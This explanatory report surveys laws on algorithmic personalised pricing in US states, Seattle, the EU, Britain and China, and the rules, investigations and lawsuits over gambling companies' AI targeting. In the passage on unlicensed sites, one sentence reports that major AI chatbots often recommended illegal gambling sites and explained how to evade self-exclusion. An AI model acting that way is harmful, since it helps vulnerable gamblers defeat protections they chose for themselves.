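New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires a business to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" when it uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

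The National Retail Federation, a trade body, sued to block the act in July 2025. It argued that the state was violating shops' freedom of speech by making them print a misleading warning about an ordinary practice. US courts generally let a state make companies disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell, if the requirement reasonably serves a purpose such as informing customers. Judge Jed Rakoff applied that test and dismissed the case in October 2025, and the act took effect the next month.

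The wording is still weak because the same notice appears whether the data raised or lowered the price. If a shop charges Buyer A $25 and Buyer B $20, as in the earlier worked example, neither can tell from the notice who is paying more. Connecticut's notice, for online sellers that its ban doesn't cover, is more informative: "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". But *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a guide to the state laws by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that sellers can leave it off a discounted price. A seller could therefore avoid the notice by setting a high standard price and giving most people some discount.

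Since May 2022, the European Union has similarly required online sellers to tell consumers before they buy if an automated system personalised the price. The rule doesn't cover prices that change only with demand, and sellers don't have to reveal which data they used or what other people pay. The European Commission is also planning a Digital Fairness Act. In a 2025 consultation, it asked whether personalised pricing needs stricter rules, and it scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

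Britain left the EU before that duty took effect and has no equivalent. It relies on general consumer law, which forbids sellers to mislead customers or leave out information they need. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, without going to court. Its best-known pricing case concerned tickets for the band Oasis, which Ticketmaster sold in 2024. The authority objected that Ticketmaster had sold some seats as "platinum" for almost two and a half times the standard price without offering anything extra, and hadn't told people in the queue that standing tickets came at two prices. Ticketmaster agreed in 2025 to give fans clearer information about prices in advance. The authority found no evidence that an algorithm had raised prices in real time, and everyone who reached the front of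 the queue at the same moment saw the same prices, so the case didn't test how the law treats personalised prices.

In the United States, the FTC proposed a policy statement on August 19, 2026 that could create something like the EU's duty without a new law from Congress. According to Greenberg Traurig, the agency said it has no authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, but that a business may break existing law if it doesn't tell consumers how it uses their data to set a price. GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores* reports that the draft covers undisclosed discounts as well as surcharges, and that the agency opened it for public comment. A final statement would only explain how the FTC reads the law. If a company fought a case, a judge would have to decide whether failing to disclose the use of data deceives consumers.

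### Bans on personalised grocery prices

Maryland was the first state to restrict personalised prices for food. Governor Wes Moore signed the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* on April 28, 2026. The Act uses the term "dynamic pricing" to mean setting a price for one consumer from that consumer's personal data. It applies to food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and to food delivery services, and covers only food that is free of sales tax. These businesses may not use personal data to charge someone a higher price, or use data about race, sex or another protected trait to deny a customer something that others get.

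The exceptions include loyalty programmes, promotions, offers to keep a customer from leaving, subscriptions, and differences in cost. A shop can also charge a higher personal price if the customer consents, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The attorney general's office can seek up to $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 from repeat offenders (DLA Piper, 2026). But it must first give the company 45 days to fix the violation, and it can't penalise one that is fixed in time. Customers can't sue, so a company that expects a warning has little financial reason to stop before it arrives.

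The ban on "higher" prices also raises the question of what a price must be higher than. Joanne Ro, the founder of MarketLex, points to this problem in *Maryland enacts a first-of-its-kind surveillance pricing law, but there are loopholes*. If a shop posts a price of $25 for everyone and emails Buyer B a $5 coupon, as in the earlier example, it has personalised its prices, but no one pays more than the posted price.

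The act's focus on individuals leaves another gap. An earlier version also barred shops from using personal data to raise prices for a group of consumers, but lawmakers removed that ban. Pricing models usually group customers by type, so a shop could charge everyone it classed as a rushed parent 50 cents more and argue that the price wasn't specific to any one of them. Consumer Reports, which had supported a stronger bill, complained of "too many industry-friendly loopholes" and weak enforcement.

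New Jersey's law is tighter on both points. The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026), signed on July 23, covers price differences among groups as well as individuals, whether the personal price is higher or lower. It also applies to more goods, including cleaning products, toiletries and pet food. Shops may still charge different prices because of reasonable differences in cost, give discounts under published rules that apply equally to everyone who qualifies, and run loyalty programmes. A discount has to be a reduction from a price at which the shop recently and regularly sold the product, so a shop can't invent a high price just to cut it.

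That rule stops sellers from using a list price that nobody pays, but it is less effective against a high price that some people do pay. In the example, A buys at $25, so B's coupon is a discount from a genuine price.

New Jersey's law was also the first of these state laws to let consumers sue, including in class actions, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). Few people would go to court over the 80-cent gap between the cheapest and most expensive eggs in the Instacart test. But New Jersey's consumer fraud law allows triple damages, so 100,000 shoppers who each overpaid by 80 cents could claim $240,000 in a class action. The attorney general can sue too.

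Connecticut bans sellers from charging individuals or groups different prices using personal data collected through technology, whether by the seller or by someone else. The ban excludes specified discounts, loyalty programmes, offers to win or keep customers, and price differences justified by costs or market conditions. These exclusions resemble Maryland's, and the ban's effect will depend a good deal on how regulators interpret them.

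Seattle's council voted 7 to 2 on September 22, 2026, to ban personalised pricing by large grocery retailers, and Mayor Katie Wilson signed the ban on October 5. Lynch (2026), in *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*, reports that these retailers may not use information such as browsing history, race, employment status or chatbot conversations to change what a customer pays, online or in shops. Ordinary coupons and open discounts for groups such as veterans remain legal.

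The version of the bill that GeekWire described in August set penalties of up to $3,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones, plus damages. The city attorney could sue any shop the law covered, while customers could sue only chains with at least 25 shops in the state. The bill also capped the penalties in a single collective action at $1 million. The council's staff warned that the city attorney's office might struggle to enforce the law without extra money, because investigations could involve large amounts of data, but the office said it could manage.

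Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck, who sponsored Seattle's law, dropped a plan to ban electronic shelf labels after grocery workers said the labels made their jobs easier. The law instead stops shops from showing personalised prices on them. New Jersey will block most new labels for a year from February 2027 while a state agency studies them. GeekWire found no evidence that shops have used these labels to show people individual prices, and the labels aren't well suited to this because several shoppers can read one at once. Supermarkets usually personalise what people pay through digital coupons.

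Instacart's price tests helped build support for all these laws, but most of them would not have stopped the tests. Instacart said it assigned prices at random, without personal data, and the laws in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey only cover pricing that uses personal data. Seattle might be different. The City of Seattle's *What Seattle Is Doing to Support Fair & Transparent Grocery Pricing* (2026) said in August that its proposal would also require shops to post prices publicly, which would be hard for a shop that charged five different prices for the same box of eggs. UFCW Local 3000, the union local that campaigned for the law, expects shoppers at the same store to pay the same price for the same product, according to McIntosh's *Seattle to ban 'surveillance pricing' of groceries* (2026).

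Since January 2022, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has banned home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new one. Insurers had been raising premiums each year for people who didn't shop around, a form of personalised pricing that treated loyalty as a sign that a customer was less sensitive to price. The regulator expected cheap deals for new customers to become rarer but estimated that customers as a whole would save £4.2 billion over ten years.

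### General bans with exceptions

Maryland's and Seattle's grocery laws don't cover other businesses suspected of personalised pricing. Consumer Reports' *Seattle City Council votes to ban surveillance pricing in sale of groceries* notes that the organisation recently found that Uber and Lyft often charge people very different prices for the same ride within minutes. That doesn't prove that the companies used personal data, but neither law would apply if they did.

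New York State's One Fair Price Act would ban any price that an algorithm sets, even partly, by using personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. Businesses also couldn't advertise such a price or collect and share data to help set one. The exceptions include qualifying discounts and loyalty programmes, some insurance, and prices that reflect a credit report. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that businesses whose algorithms change prices more than once a day without using personal data would have to disclose this. The attorney general could seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, or the profit from the violation if that is larger. During negotiations, lawmakers removed a right for individuals to sue.

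Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026 to act on the bill and had not signed it as of mid-November, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature changes it the following year, and supporters fear that Hochul will use this power to weaken the ban. If she signed it on the last day, the ban would begin in late June 2027.

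New York City's bill uses almost the same definition, and the council passed it by 44 votes to 5. The city's consumer protection department could fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes this as $1,000 per transaction, so a company that personalised 10,000 orders could in theory owe $10 million. Discounts and loyalty programmes would remain legal if they are genuine and open. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, had asked the council to let New Yorkers sue as well. On December 4, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting the signature of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who has praised it. A city bill becomes law without the mayor's signature if he takes no action for 30 days.

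China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, bars companies from using automated decisions to treat people "unreasonably" differently on price. Rules on recommendation algorithms, introduced in 2022, prohibit this when it is based on a user's preferences or buying habits. Chinese shoppers had complained for years that apps charged loyal customers more than new ones, a practice they call "killing the regulars". Serious breaches of the 2021 law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's turnover. The bans cover only unreasonable differences, and separate competition guidelines treat a limited introductory offer for new users as reasonable, although it also means that regulars pay more.

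### Software that pools competitors' data

Some laws on pricing algorithms deal with competition, not shoppers' data. Suppose ten landlords in a city give their private rent figures to the same software company, and its program advises each of them to ask for $2,200 a month. Every tenant pays the same, so the rent isn't personalised, but the landlords may have stopped competing. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can sometimes keep prices high even when sellers don't pool private data, and these laws may not cover that.

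California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, covers any method that two or more companies use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. A company breaks the law if it uses such a method as part of an illegal agreement, or pressures another company into adopting the recommended price. The law also aims to make it easier for lawsuits alleging a conspiracy to get past the first stage in court. Since the same date, Connecticut has barred software that uses competitors' private data to advise landlords on rents, and a similar New Jersey law takes effect in July 2027. Seattle banned the use of algorithms to coordinate rents in 2025, and the Seattle City Council's *Council passes Councilmember Moore's legislation to help prevent renter displacement* (2025) lists seven other cities with similar bans, including San Francisco and Philadelphia.

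Laws on pricing with competitors' data don't cover a grocer that sets personal prices using only its own loyalty records. A software vendor that combines sales data from several rival grocers to estimate how shoppers respond to prices would have to consider both these laws and those on personalised pricing.

### A loyalty coupon under three laws

Targeted loyalty discounts are the most common form of personalised pricing in supermarkets and the hardest case for a ban. Suppose a chain sells coffee for $5. Its loyalty records show that one member buys coffee only when it is cheap, while her neighbour, also a member, buys it every week at any price. The chain's model selects the first member for an emailed $1 discount, and her neighbour gets nothing.

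In Maryland this is legal. Both shoppers face the same $5 posted price, and the law exempts loyalty programmes anyway.

The August version of Seattle's bill allowed a shop to use purchase history for this coupon if the customer had joined the programme and the shop disclosed the criteria. A shop could easily publish a rule such as "$1 off for members who have bought coffee less than twice in the past three months". The neighbour could then read the rule and stop buying coffee for a while to qualify. A model that weighs hundreds of purchases would be much harder to describe usefully, so the disclosure requirement may push shops towards simpler rules. The coupon would become illegal if the model also used the member's browsing history.

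New Jersey probably allows it as well. A legislative committee's statement on an earlier version of the bill listed "coupons to individual customers based on their purchases" among the permitted loyalty discounts. The shop couldn't use the data for another purpose without the customer's consent. Consumer Reports wants the state to make shops publish the criteria for loyalty discounts, so that they don't become "secret price discrimination".

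New York's unsigned act may be stricter. Greenberg Traurig thinks most businesses might have to give every loyalty programme member the same benefits, though they could use past purchases in some cases.

These exceptions could leave most of a grocer's sales open to personalised pricing, if most of its customers use a loyalty card and the law lets it personalise coupons for members. The Northwest Grocery Retail Association thinks Seattle's exception is too narrow because it excludes shoppers who don't join. It gives the example of DoorDash's membership, which costs $10 a month. Someone who can't afford the fee would miss the discounts.

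### Disclosure, bans and the loss of discounts

Campaigners argue that a notice helps only people who can do something about it. Someone who needs dinner tonight and has one supermarket nearby will pay the price on the screen with or without a notice. A supporter of New Jersey's laws told News From The States that families can postpone a holiday but not their food or rent. In economic theory, too, the buyers who lose most from personalised pricing are those with no good alternative. The notices in the OECD's experiment had no confirmed effect on buying. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that shoppers used to benefit from being more or less anonymous when a shop set its price, and that a notice doesn't restore this anonymity. EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) calls the state's disclosure act a good first step but predicts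 that a ban will protect people much better.

Disclosure has advantages apart from how shoppers react to it. It helps journalists and regulators identify companies to investigate, and some companies may stop personalising prices rather than display an unflattering notice beside them. Companies can also still offer some customers lower prices.

Those lower prices are the best argument against a ban. A seller that has to charge everyone the same price usually won't choose the lowest one it offers today. In the earlier example it would charge $22.14, so B would lose his $20 price and become less likely to buy. If B is poorer than A, the ban hurts the person it was supposed to help. When shops compete closely, like the two tyre shops, a ban could raise the average price. Dubé and Misra found that removing only some of ZipRecruiter's data often left buyers worse off than removing none, which is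 a reason for caution about laws that forbid sellers from using browsing history but let them use purchase history.

Retailers add that fear of lawsuits will end discounts that the laws allow. Drew Ambrogi of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told GeekWire that compliance departments may treat anything ambiguous as forbidden. NetChoice (2026), another industry group, warned New York City that its definition was broad enough to cover everyday personalised discounts and that different rules in each city would confuse businesses. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) made a similar case on behalf of large employers.

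The industry exaggerated some of its claims. Protect Seattle Savings, a group that Kroger and Albertsons fund, sent texts claiming that the Seattle bill put loyalty rewards "on the chopping block", although the bill protected them. None of the US laws bans student or senior discounts, volume deals or sales open to everyone. Shops can still use these to help poorer customers, though less precisely. The discounts most at risk are those a model picks for one person outside a loyalty programme.

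Industry groups asked Seattle to let algorithms lower prices but not raise them. The $25 list price with B's $5 coupon would comply with that rule. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, objected that retailers would inflate the list price and then discount it to the most each person would pay. A rule against increases can therefore do very little unless the law also controls the list price.

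In the example, an effective ban would help A slightly more than it hurt B. With different customers or more competition, the harm could outweigh the benefit. Seattle's council staff found it "difficult to ascertain" whether limits on personalised discounts would raise shoppers' costs overall. That fairly summarises the economics, and neither side has produced grocery data that would settle the question.

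### Compliance so far

Lawmakers acted on limited evidence. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. It also cited a television investigation into Target, whose app changed prices depending on whether the shopper was in the store. California prosecutors had already sued Target under existing law over prices that were lower in the car park than in the shop, and Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle the case.

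New York's disclosure act is the only one of these US laws that has been in force for a full year. The clearest sign of how companies are complying came in January 2026, when the attorney general complained that shoppers had to go through fine print to find Instacart's notice. No published study has measured whether the act changed prices or how many companies display the required notice. Maryland's 45-day grace period meant the state could not have sued anyone before mid-November. The other US bans have not taken effect.

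Researchers could compare the same supermarket chains in Maryland and neighbouring Virginia before and after October 2026. They would need the prices people paid after coupons, because posted prices could stay the same while shops changed who got a discount. If the law made shops cut back on coupons, poorer members' bills should rise in Maryland relative to Virginia. If shops moved their personalised pricing into loyalty programmes, little would change. Seattle may be easier to study from September 2027, since the August version of its bill required shops to keep records of prices and discounts for three years.

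## Rules, investigations and lawsuits on gambling algorithms

Few of the new pricing laws will affect bonus bets, because customers receive them as discounts. But gambling companies need a licence, and the authority that issues it can set conditions on the data they use, the offers they send, the games they run and how they watch for harm. Rules on the algorithms themselves are newer and rarer.

Great Britain has gone furthest with licence conditions. Most of the conditions introduced since 2024 come from the government's April 2023 white paper, *High Stakes*.

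| Where the rule acts | What British companies must do | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Data and consent | Ask customers which products they want marketing about, and by which channels | May 1, 2025 |
| VIP programmes | Check a customer's finances and look for signs of harm before making them a VIP | October 31, 2020 |
| Bonuses | Require bets of no more than ten times the bonus, and keep sports and casino offers separate | January 19, 2026 |
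| Speed of play | Make each online slot spin last at least 2.5 seconds, with no autoplay | October 31, 2021 |
| Stakes | Cap online slot stakes at £5 a spin, or £2 for customers under 25 | April 9 and May 21, 2025 |
| Monitoring | Detect signs of harm, act on them, and stop marketing to people with strong signs | September 12, 2022 |
| Finances | Check public records for debt problems once net deposits pass £150 in 30 days | February 28, 2025 |

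None of these rules tells a company how to build a model, but several limit what it can do with the model's predictions.

### VIPs, consent and bonuses

When the Gambling Commission announced the VIP rules in 2020, it said its pressure on companies had already cut the number of VIPs by 70%. The government later put the fall at about 90%. Both figures count only the customers that companies label as VIPs, and a company can drop the label while sending a customer the same bonuses. The operator mentioned earlier provides better evidence of a real change, because it sharply cut its dependence on high-spending customers. But it is only one company, and its figures don't show whether its former VIPs gambled less or moved to other operators.

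Under the consent rule, customers who make no choice should now get no direct marketing, and agreeing to emails about football bets no longer counts as agreeing to texts about slots. In the Sky Betting case, the appeal judges found that RTM had most likely opted in by ticking one box. Today he would have several boxes to tick, but he would probably still decide on the day he opened the account. A customer who loses control two years later has to go back and change those choices.

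The cap on wagering requirements lowers the expected cost of claiming a bonus. If a £10 bonus requires £500 of bets, the customer loses £25 on average at a 5% house edge, which is more than the bonus is worth. With the cap, the customer has to bet at most £100 and loses £5 on average. The ban on mixed offers limits targeting, because a company can no longer reward a football bettor with free spins on a faster game.

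Since 2019, Sweden has had a blunter rule, which lets a gambling company give a customer a bonus only the first time he gambles with it. The company can't send free bets to existing customers, even if an uplift model is good at finding the ones who would respond.

### Stakes and speed

Limits on stakes and spin speed apply whatever a model predicts about a customer. At 2.5 seconds a spin, a customer can play 1,440 spins an hour. With a 5% house edge, they lose an average of £360 an hour at £5 a spin and £144 at £2. The limits therefore slow losses in the worst sessions but don't stop customers from losing more than they can afford.

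The Commission's quarterly figures show that revenue from online slots kept rising in the months after the stake limits began. This suggests that the limits did not drive large numbers of slot players away from licensed sites. It doesn't prove that the limits failed, because most people were already staking less than £5 and the limits were meant to protect a minority.

### Duties to notice and act

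The British monitoring rule comes closest to linking the two uses of customer data that DraftKings kept apart. If a company's own process finds strong signs of harm, the company must stop marketing to that customer and prevent them from taking up new bonuses. The rule's effect depends largely on where the company sets the threshold for "strong".

The debt check looks only at public records, such as bankruptcies and court judgments. The white paper also proposed a closer look at anyone who loses £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days, with lower thresholds for people under 25. An average customer in the top 1% by stakes, who loses about £10,300 a year, would probably exceed the 90-day threshold. In August 2024 the Commission began a pilot with credit reference agencies to test whether companies could make these assessments without asking customers for payslips. Bettors and the racing industry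 objected that the checks would intrude on customers' privacy and drive them away.

Dutch rules are stricter. Companies have a duty of care that requires them to analyse customers' behaviour and step in when it looks harmful. Since October 2024 they have also had to check whether a customer can afford it before accepting net deposits of more than €700 a month, or €300 for customers under 25. This check relies on the customer's income rather than a difficult prediction about addiction.

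Spain's regulator is building its own monitoring system. According to ACMA, the system will use AI to analyse more than 60 indicators, including deposits and the frequency of sessions, across all licensed companies. If it works, it will detect gamblers who spread their losses across several sites, which no single company can do.

### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people

The European Union leaves most gambling law to its member states, but its AI Act applies to betting companies. Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. One ban covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", if this materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

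Suppose a betting company gives a €10 bonus to a man with three overdue loans because its uplift model predicts that the bonus will raise his losses this week from €40 to €75. The company offers the bonus openly, so the ban on deceptive techniques probably doesn't apply. The ban on exploiting vulnerability might, but an authority would have to prove that each of its conditions was met.

The software has to be an AI system, meaning roughly that it infers how to produce its output from data. A trained uplift model should qualify, but a rule an employee wrote by hand, such as a bonus for everyone who deposits €1,000, probably would not, even if it picked the same man.

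The gambler also has to be vulnerable in one of the listed ways. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 mention over-indebtedness as a situation that may count. The list doesn't include addiction, so an authority would have to argue that a severe gambling disorder is a disability.

The hardest part is showing that the system exploits his debt. The model may have no record of the loans, and it sends the same bonus to thousands of people who owe nothing. The company would argue that it looks for customers who respond to bonuses, whatever the reason. But the Act covers a system whose objective *or effect* is to distort behaviour, so the company need not have intended the distortion. If people in debt were a much larger share of those who got bonuses than of all customers, an authority could argue that the model had learned to find them from other data.

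The next question is whether the bonus distorts his behaviour. The predicted extra loss of €35 is good evidence that it changes what he does, but any successful advert does that, and the Act doesn't ban advertising. The case would be much stronger if the bonus came after a failed deposit, or just after he had tried to lower his limit.

The harm must also be significant. He is only €25 worse off after the bonus, but the same loss every week for a year would total €1,300, which could make him miss loan payments.

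On this reading, a company that knew about a gambler's debts and used them to select him would probably breach Article 5. It is less clear whether a company would breach it by using an ordinary uplift model that selected him based on his betting. No public decision applying Article 5 to a betting company has settled the question.

### Australia's watching brief

Australia has no rule aimed at betting companies' AI. The states and territories license the companies. ACMA does not set the government's AI policy, and says its April report is meant to inform its own work. In the report, ACMA repeats the competition regulator's warning about "hyper-nudging", in which a system keeps adjusting its prompts to each person to steer their choices.

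Australia's national self-exclusion register, BetStop, opened in August 2023. Betting companies can't take bets from people on the register or send them marketing, but they can still use models to target customers who haven't signed up.

### The proposed federal law in the United States

States regulate betting in the US. Americans bet almost $167 billion on sports in 2025 and lost almost $17 billion, or about 10 cents of each dollar, according to *Massachusetts regulator launches full review* (Fang, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of press reports.

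The SAFE Bet Act, which Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko first introduced in 2024, would set national minimum standards. It would bar companies from using AI to track an individual's gambling, to create offers for one person or to create products such as bets on the next pitch. It would also limit customers to five deposits in 24 hours and require affordability checks on heavy bettors.

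Congress has not passed the SAFE Bet Act. Tonko called for its passage again in August, according to Legal Sports Report's *Tonko Unhappy With FanDuel's Response, Calls For Passage Of SAFE Bet Act*. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The ban on individual offers would apply directly to DraftKings' elasticity model. The ban on tracking is more problematic, because a risk-detection model also has to track individuals. Without a clear exception for protecting customers, the law could stop companies from doing the risk detection that Britain requires.

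The deposit limit might also be less effective than it seems. Front Office Sports' *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program Preyed on Gambling Addicts* describes a customer who says she made 446 deposits totalling more than $208,000 between January 1 and April 2 after becoming a VIP. That averages just under five deposits a day, at about $466 each, so a limit of five a day would have stopped her only on her worst days.

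### What state regulators are asking

On September 24, 2026, five days after the *New York Times* published its report on DraftKings, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission announced a review of AI at every sports-betting company in the state. Tupikova (2026) writes in *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* that staff were also told to question DraftKings about the story. Fang reports that the commission already had a working group on AI in gambling and had commissioned a study of the subject from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, in November 2025.

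Commissioner Paul Brodeur said that Massachusetts is one of the few states, and possibly the only one, whose betting rules mention AI. Its 2023 data rules bar companies from using personal information to promote bets or offers based on a customer's inactivity or their actual or predicted income or debt. They also ban algorithms that a company knows or could reasonably expect will make its platform more addictive.

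These rules fit the allegations quite closely. If FanDuel used customers' data to find people taking a break and draw them back, as its former employee says, doing so in Massachusetts would appear to break the rule on inactivity. The words "reasonably expected" also mean a company can't protect itself simply by not studying harm.

The elasticity model is harder for the commission to act on, because it scored online-casino players and Massachusetts licenses online sports betting but not online casinos. The commission would have to find a similar model behind DraftKings' sports promotions. DraftKings denies that its marketing is unfair or targets customers improperly.

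The Louisiana Gaming Control Board put off renewing DraftKings' five-year licence on October 15 and gave it a four-month permit instead (Pearson, *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*, 2026). The permit runs to February 19, 2027, while the state investigates the company's use of AI and issues involving its shareholders, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings Louisiana License Extension* (2026). Ohio has proposed limiting when companies can advertise to customers who have switched on responsible-gambling tools. Maine has no rule on AI in gambling, and its regulator is only monitoring the matter (Tupikova, *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling*, 2026).

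Louisiana's step may put the most pressure on DraftKings, because the company has to satisfy the board when its licence is up for renewal, whereas in a lawsuit the bettors have to prove that it harmed them.

### The questions from Congress

The congressional inquiry began with FanDuel. A 2024 video that became public in July 2026 showed the baseball player Bryce Harper greeting Terry Thompson, a FanDuel VIP whose total losses later passed $1.8 million. On August 10, Blumenthal, Tonko and Foushee (2026) asked the company whether it trains VIP managers to build personal relationships with customers to encourage more gambling, and whether it would suspend the programme. Four days later, FanDuel mentioned a machine-learning check on unusual deposits in its *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko's Request for Information* (2026). Tonko said that the company was hiding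 behind a "broken" model of responsible gaming.

In October the three Democrats sent questions to DraftKings, BetMGM, Caesars, Fanatics and two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket (Tupikova, 2026, *Blumenthal Widens VIP Probe to Sportsbooks, Kalshi and Polymarket*). DraftKings replied in early November. It denied that its VIP programme targets problem gamblers and described its safeguards, its checks on hosts and its limits on the use of AI (Mitic, 2026, *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply*).

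The safeguards are hard to verify. Tupikova reports that DraftKings withheld the figures that would test the denial, which are how much VIPs lose and how much of the revenue comes from them. The three lawmakers couldn't issue a subpoena on their own because they were in the minority when they wrote. Regulators in Massachusetts and Louisiana can ask for the same figures, and DraftKings needs their permission to operate there.

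### What bettors have to prove in court

The US lawsuits are at very different stages.

| Case | Main allegation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and Harris, Massachusetts state court | The terms of a $1,000 bonus were deceptive | A judge let the main claim go to a jury on February 17, 2026 |
| Macek and others | DraftKings failed to protect addicted customers | The court dismissed claims including negligence |
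| City of Baltimore | DraftKings and FanDuel exploited problem gamblers | Filed in April 2025; no trial yet |
| Thompson and Sage, Philadelphia | VIP rewards and notifications fed addictions | Filed in March 2026; the defendants have asked for dismissal |
| Arroyo, Boston | The companies aimed offers at known problem gamblers | Filed on March 25, 2026 |
| Farley and Fox, New York federal court | The apps track behaviour and extend losses | Filed on April 27, 2026 as a class action |
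| Proposed class action, Boston | DraftKings' AI steered promotions to likely losers | Filed on September 30, 2026 |

Plaintiffs have struggled with negligence claims because they have to show that the company owed them a duty to protect them from their own gambling. Betting companies answer that addiction is a well-known risk and that they owe no such duty. The law firm Steptoe's *The Expanding Role of Consumer Protection Laws in Prediction Markets Litigation* cites the Macek ruling as an example of this defence succeeding. British companies have a duty to step in under their licences, which is one reason the same facts can be viewed so differently in Britain and the United States.

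Consumer-protection laws ban unfair or deceptive practices, so plaintiffs do not have to show that the company owed them a duty. The Massachusetts bonus case is the furthest along and also the narrowest, because it does not require proof about addiction or algorithms. Edelstein (2026) reports that a jury must decide whether the promotion made clear what customers had to do to get the full $1,000.

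A deception claim can still fail if the customer could have read the terms. In a 2025 case discussed by the law professor Rebecca Tushnet in *reasonable consumers read promotion terms on a gambling app, court rules* (2025), a customer said that when he set temporary betting limits, his VIP host promised him new promotions once the limits expired. Tushnet comments that this seems unfair even if it isn't deceptive, and that regulators could act on it without the constraints individual plaintiffs face.

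The new Boston suit challenges the algorithm itself. According to *Bettor Sues DraftKings, Alleging Its AI Model Steered Promotions to Likely Losers* (Tupikova, 2026), the plaintiff alleges that DraftKings used customers' data to find the gamblers most likely to lose and then sent them more offers. He first has to show that such a model chose the promotions that he and others in the class received. The court would then have to find the practice unfair or deceptive, even though the offers themselves may have been accurate.

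He also has to show that the targeting cost people money. In the earlier example, a bonus makes Customer X lose more, but it does no financial harm to someone like Customer Y, who would have gambled almost as much without it. A judge may decide that people like X and Y are too different to sue together. The companies' terms of use also often require private arbitration and forbid class actions.

The best evidence on this point would come from DraftKings itself. If the company withheld promotions from a random group to measure their effect, its records show how much more the other customers lost on average, and the plaintiff could demand those records before trial. The records might also help the company if they showed that most recipients hardly changed their betting.

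Baltimore's lawsuit has an advantage here, since a city seeking penalties doesn't have to work out how much a bettor lost because of a particular free bet. The city still has to prove that the companies did what it alleges.

### Do strict rules push people to unlicensed sites?

The industry's main argument against most of these rules is that gamblers will move to unlicensed sites, which ignore self-exclusion, pay no gambling tax and can send any offer. If the heaviest gamblers move first, a rule meant to protect them could leave them worse off.

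The Netherlands provides the best evidence for this. After the deposit checks began, the average loss per account at licensed sites fell by nearly a third. The regulator also estimated that by the first half of 2025 only about half of the money Dutch people lost online went to licensed companies, although more than nine in ten players used licensed sites.

Both figures can be true because a few customers lose so much. In the British records, the 1% of customers who staked the most provided 37% of revenue. If half of them left, licensed companies would keep 99.5% of their customers but lose about 19% of their revenue.

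But the licensed share can fall even if nobody moves to unlicensed sites. Suppose people lose €120 million at licensed sites and €80 million at unlicensed ones, so the licensed share is 60%. If the checks cut licensed losses to €80 million and nobody switches, the share falls to 50% and people have lost €40 million less. To tell whether people switched, the regulator needs to know whether losses at unlicensed sites rose. It can only estimate those losses, largely from web traffic and assumptions about what each visitor spends.

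Australia's experience also partly supports the industry, because banning online casinos there has not removed the demand for them. ACMA's figures imply that Australians lost about A$2.5 billion to these illegal casinos in 2024, a fifth of all online gambling losses. It is unclear whether Australians would lose less if the casinos were legal, since licensed companies could then advertise them.

A 2021 report by the accountancy firm PwC, commissioned by the gambling industry, estimated that unlicensed operators took 2.3% of online stakes in Britain, up from 1.2% two years earlier. The Gambling Commission's chief executive at the time warned that the industry might be exaggerating the threat. The share was still low, and it rose before most of the rules in the table took effect.

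The Commission's later research found that users of illegal sites include people who have excluded themselves from licensed ones, and skilled bettors whose accounts licensed companies have restricted. The skilled bettors left because of the companies' limits on winners. Self-excluded gamblers can now get around the block more easily. ACMA cites a 2025 investigation in which major AI chatbots often recommended unlicensed sites and explained how to get past self-exclusion.

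The argument is also much stronger against some rules than others. A customer has an immediate reason to look elsewhere if a company refuses his deposit or asks for his payslips, but not if he doesn't get a free bet he wasn't expecting. He may not know that a model would once have chosen him for it. Unlicensed sites do attract people with bonuses, so a ban as broad as Sweden's may drive some customers away from licensed companies. Sweden's regulator estimates that about 85% of online gambling there stays with licensed companies, with a lower share for online casinos. A rule that only stopped companies from sending offers to people with signs of harm should drive away far fewer customers.

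In American states, sportsbooks' closer competitors are prediction markets, which operate legally. The companies that run these markets say they answer to the federal commodities regulator, not state gambling authorities. A state that banned targeted bonuses at DraftKings' sportsbook might therefore leave Kalshi, a prediction market, free to send them to the same people.
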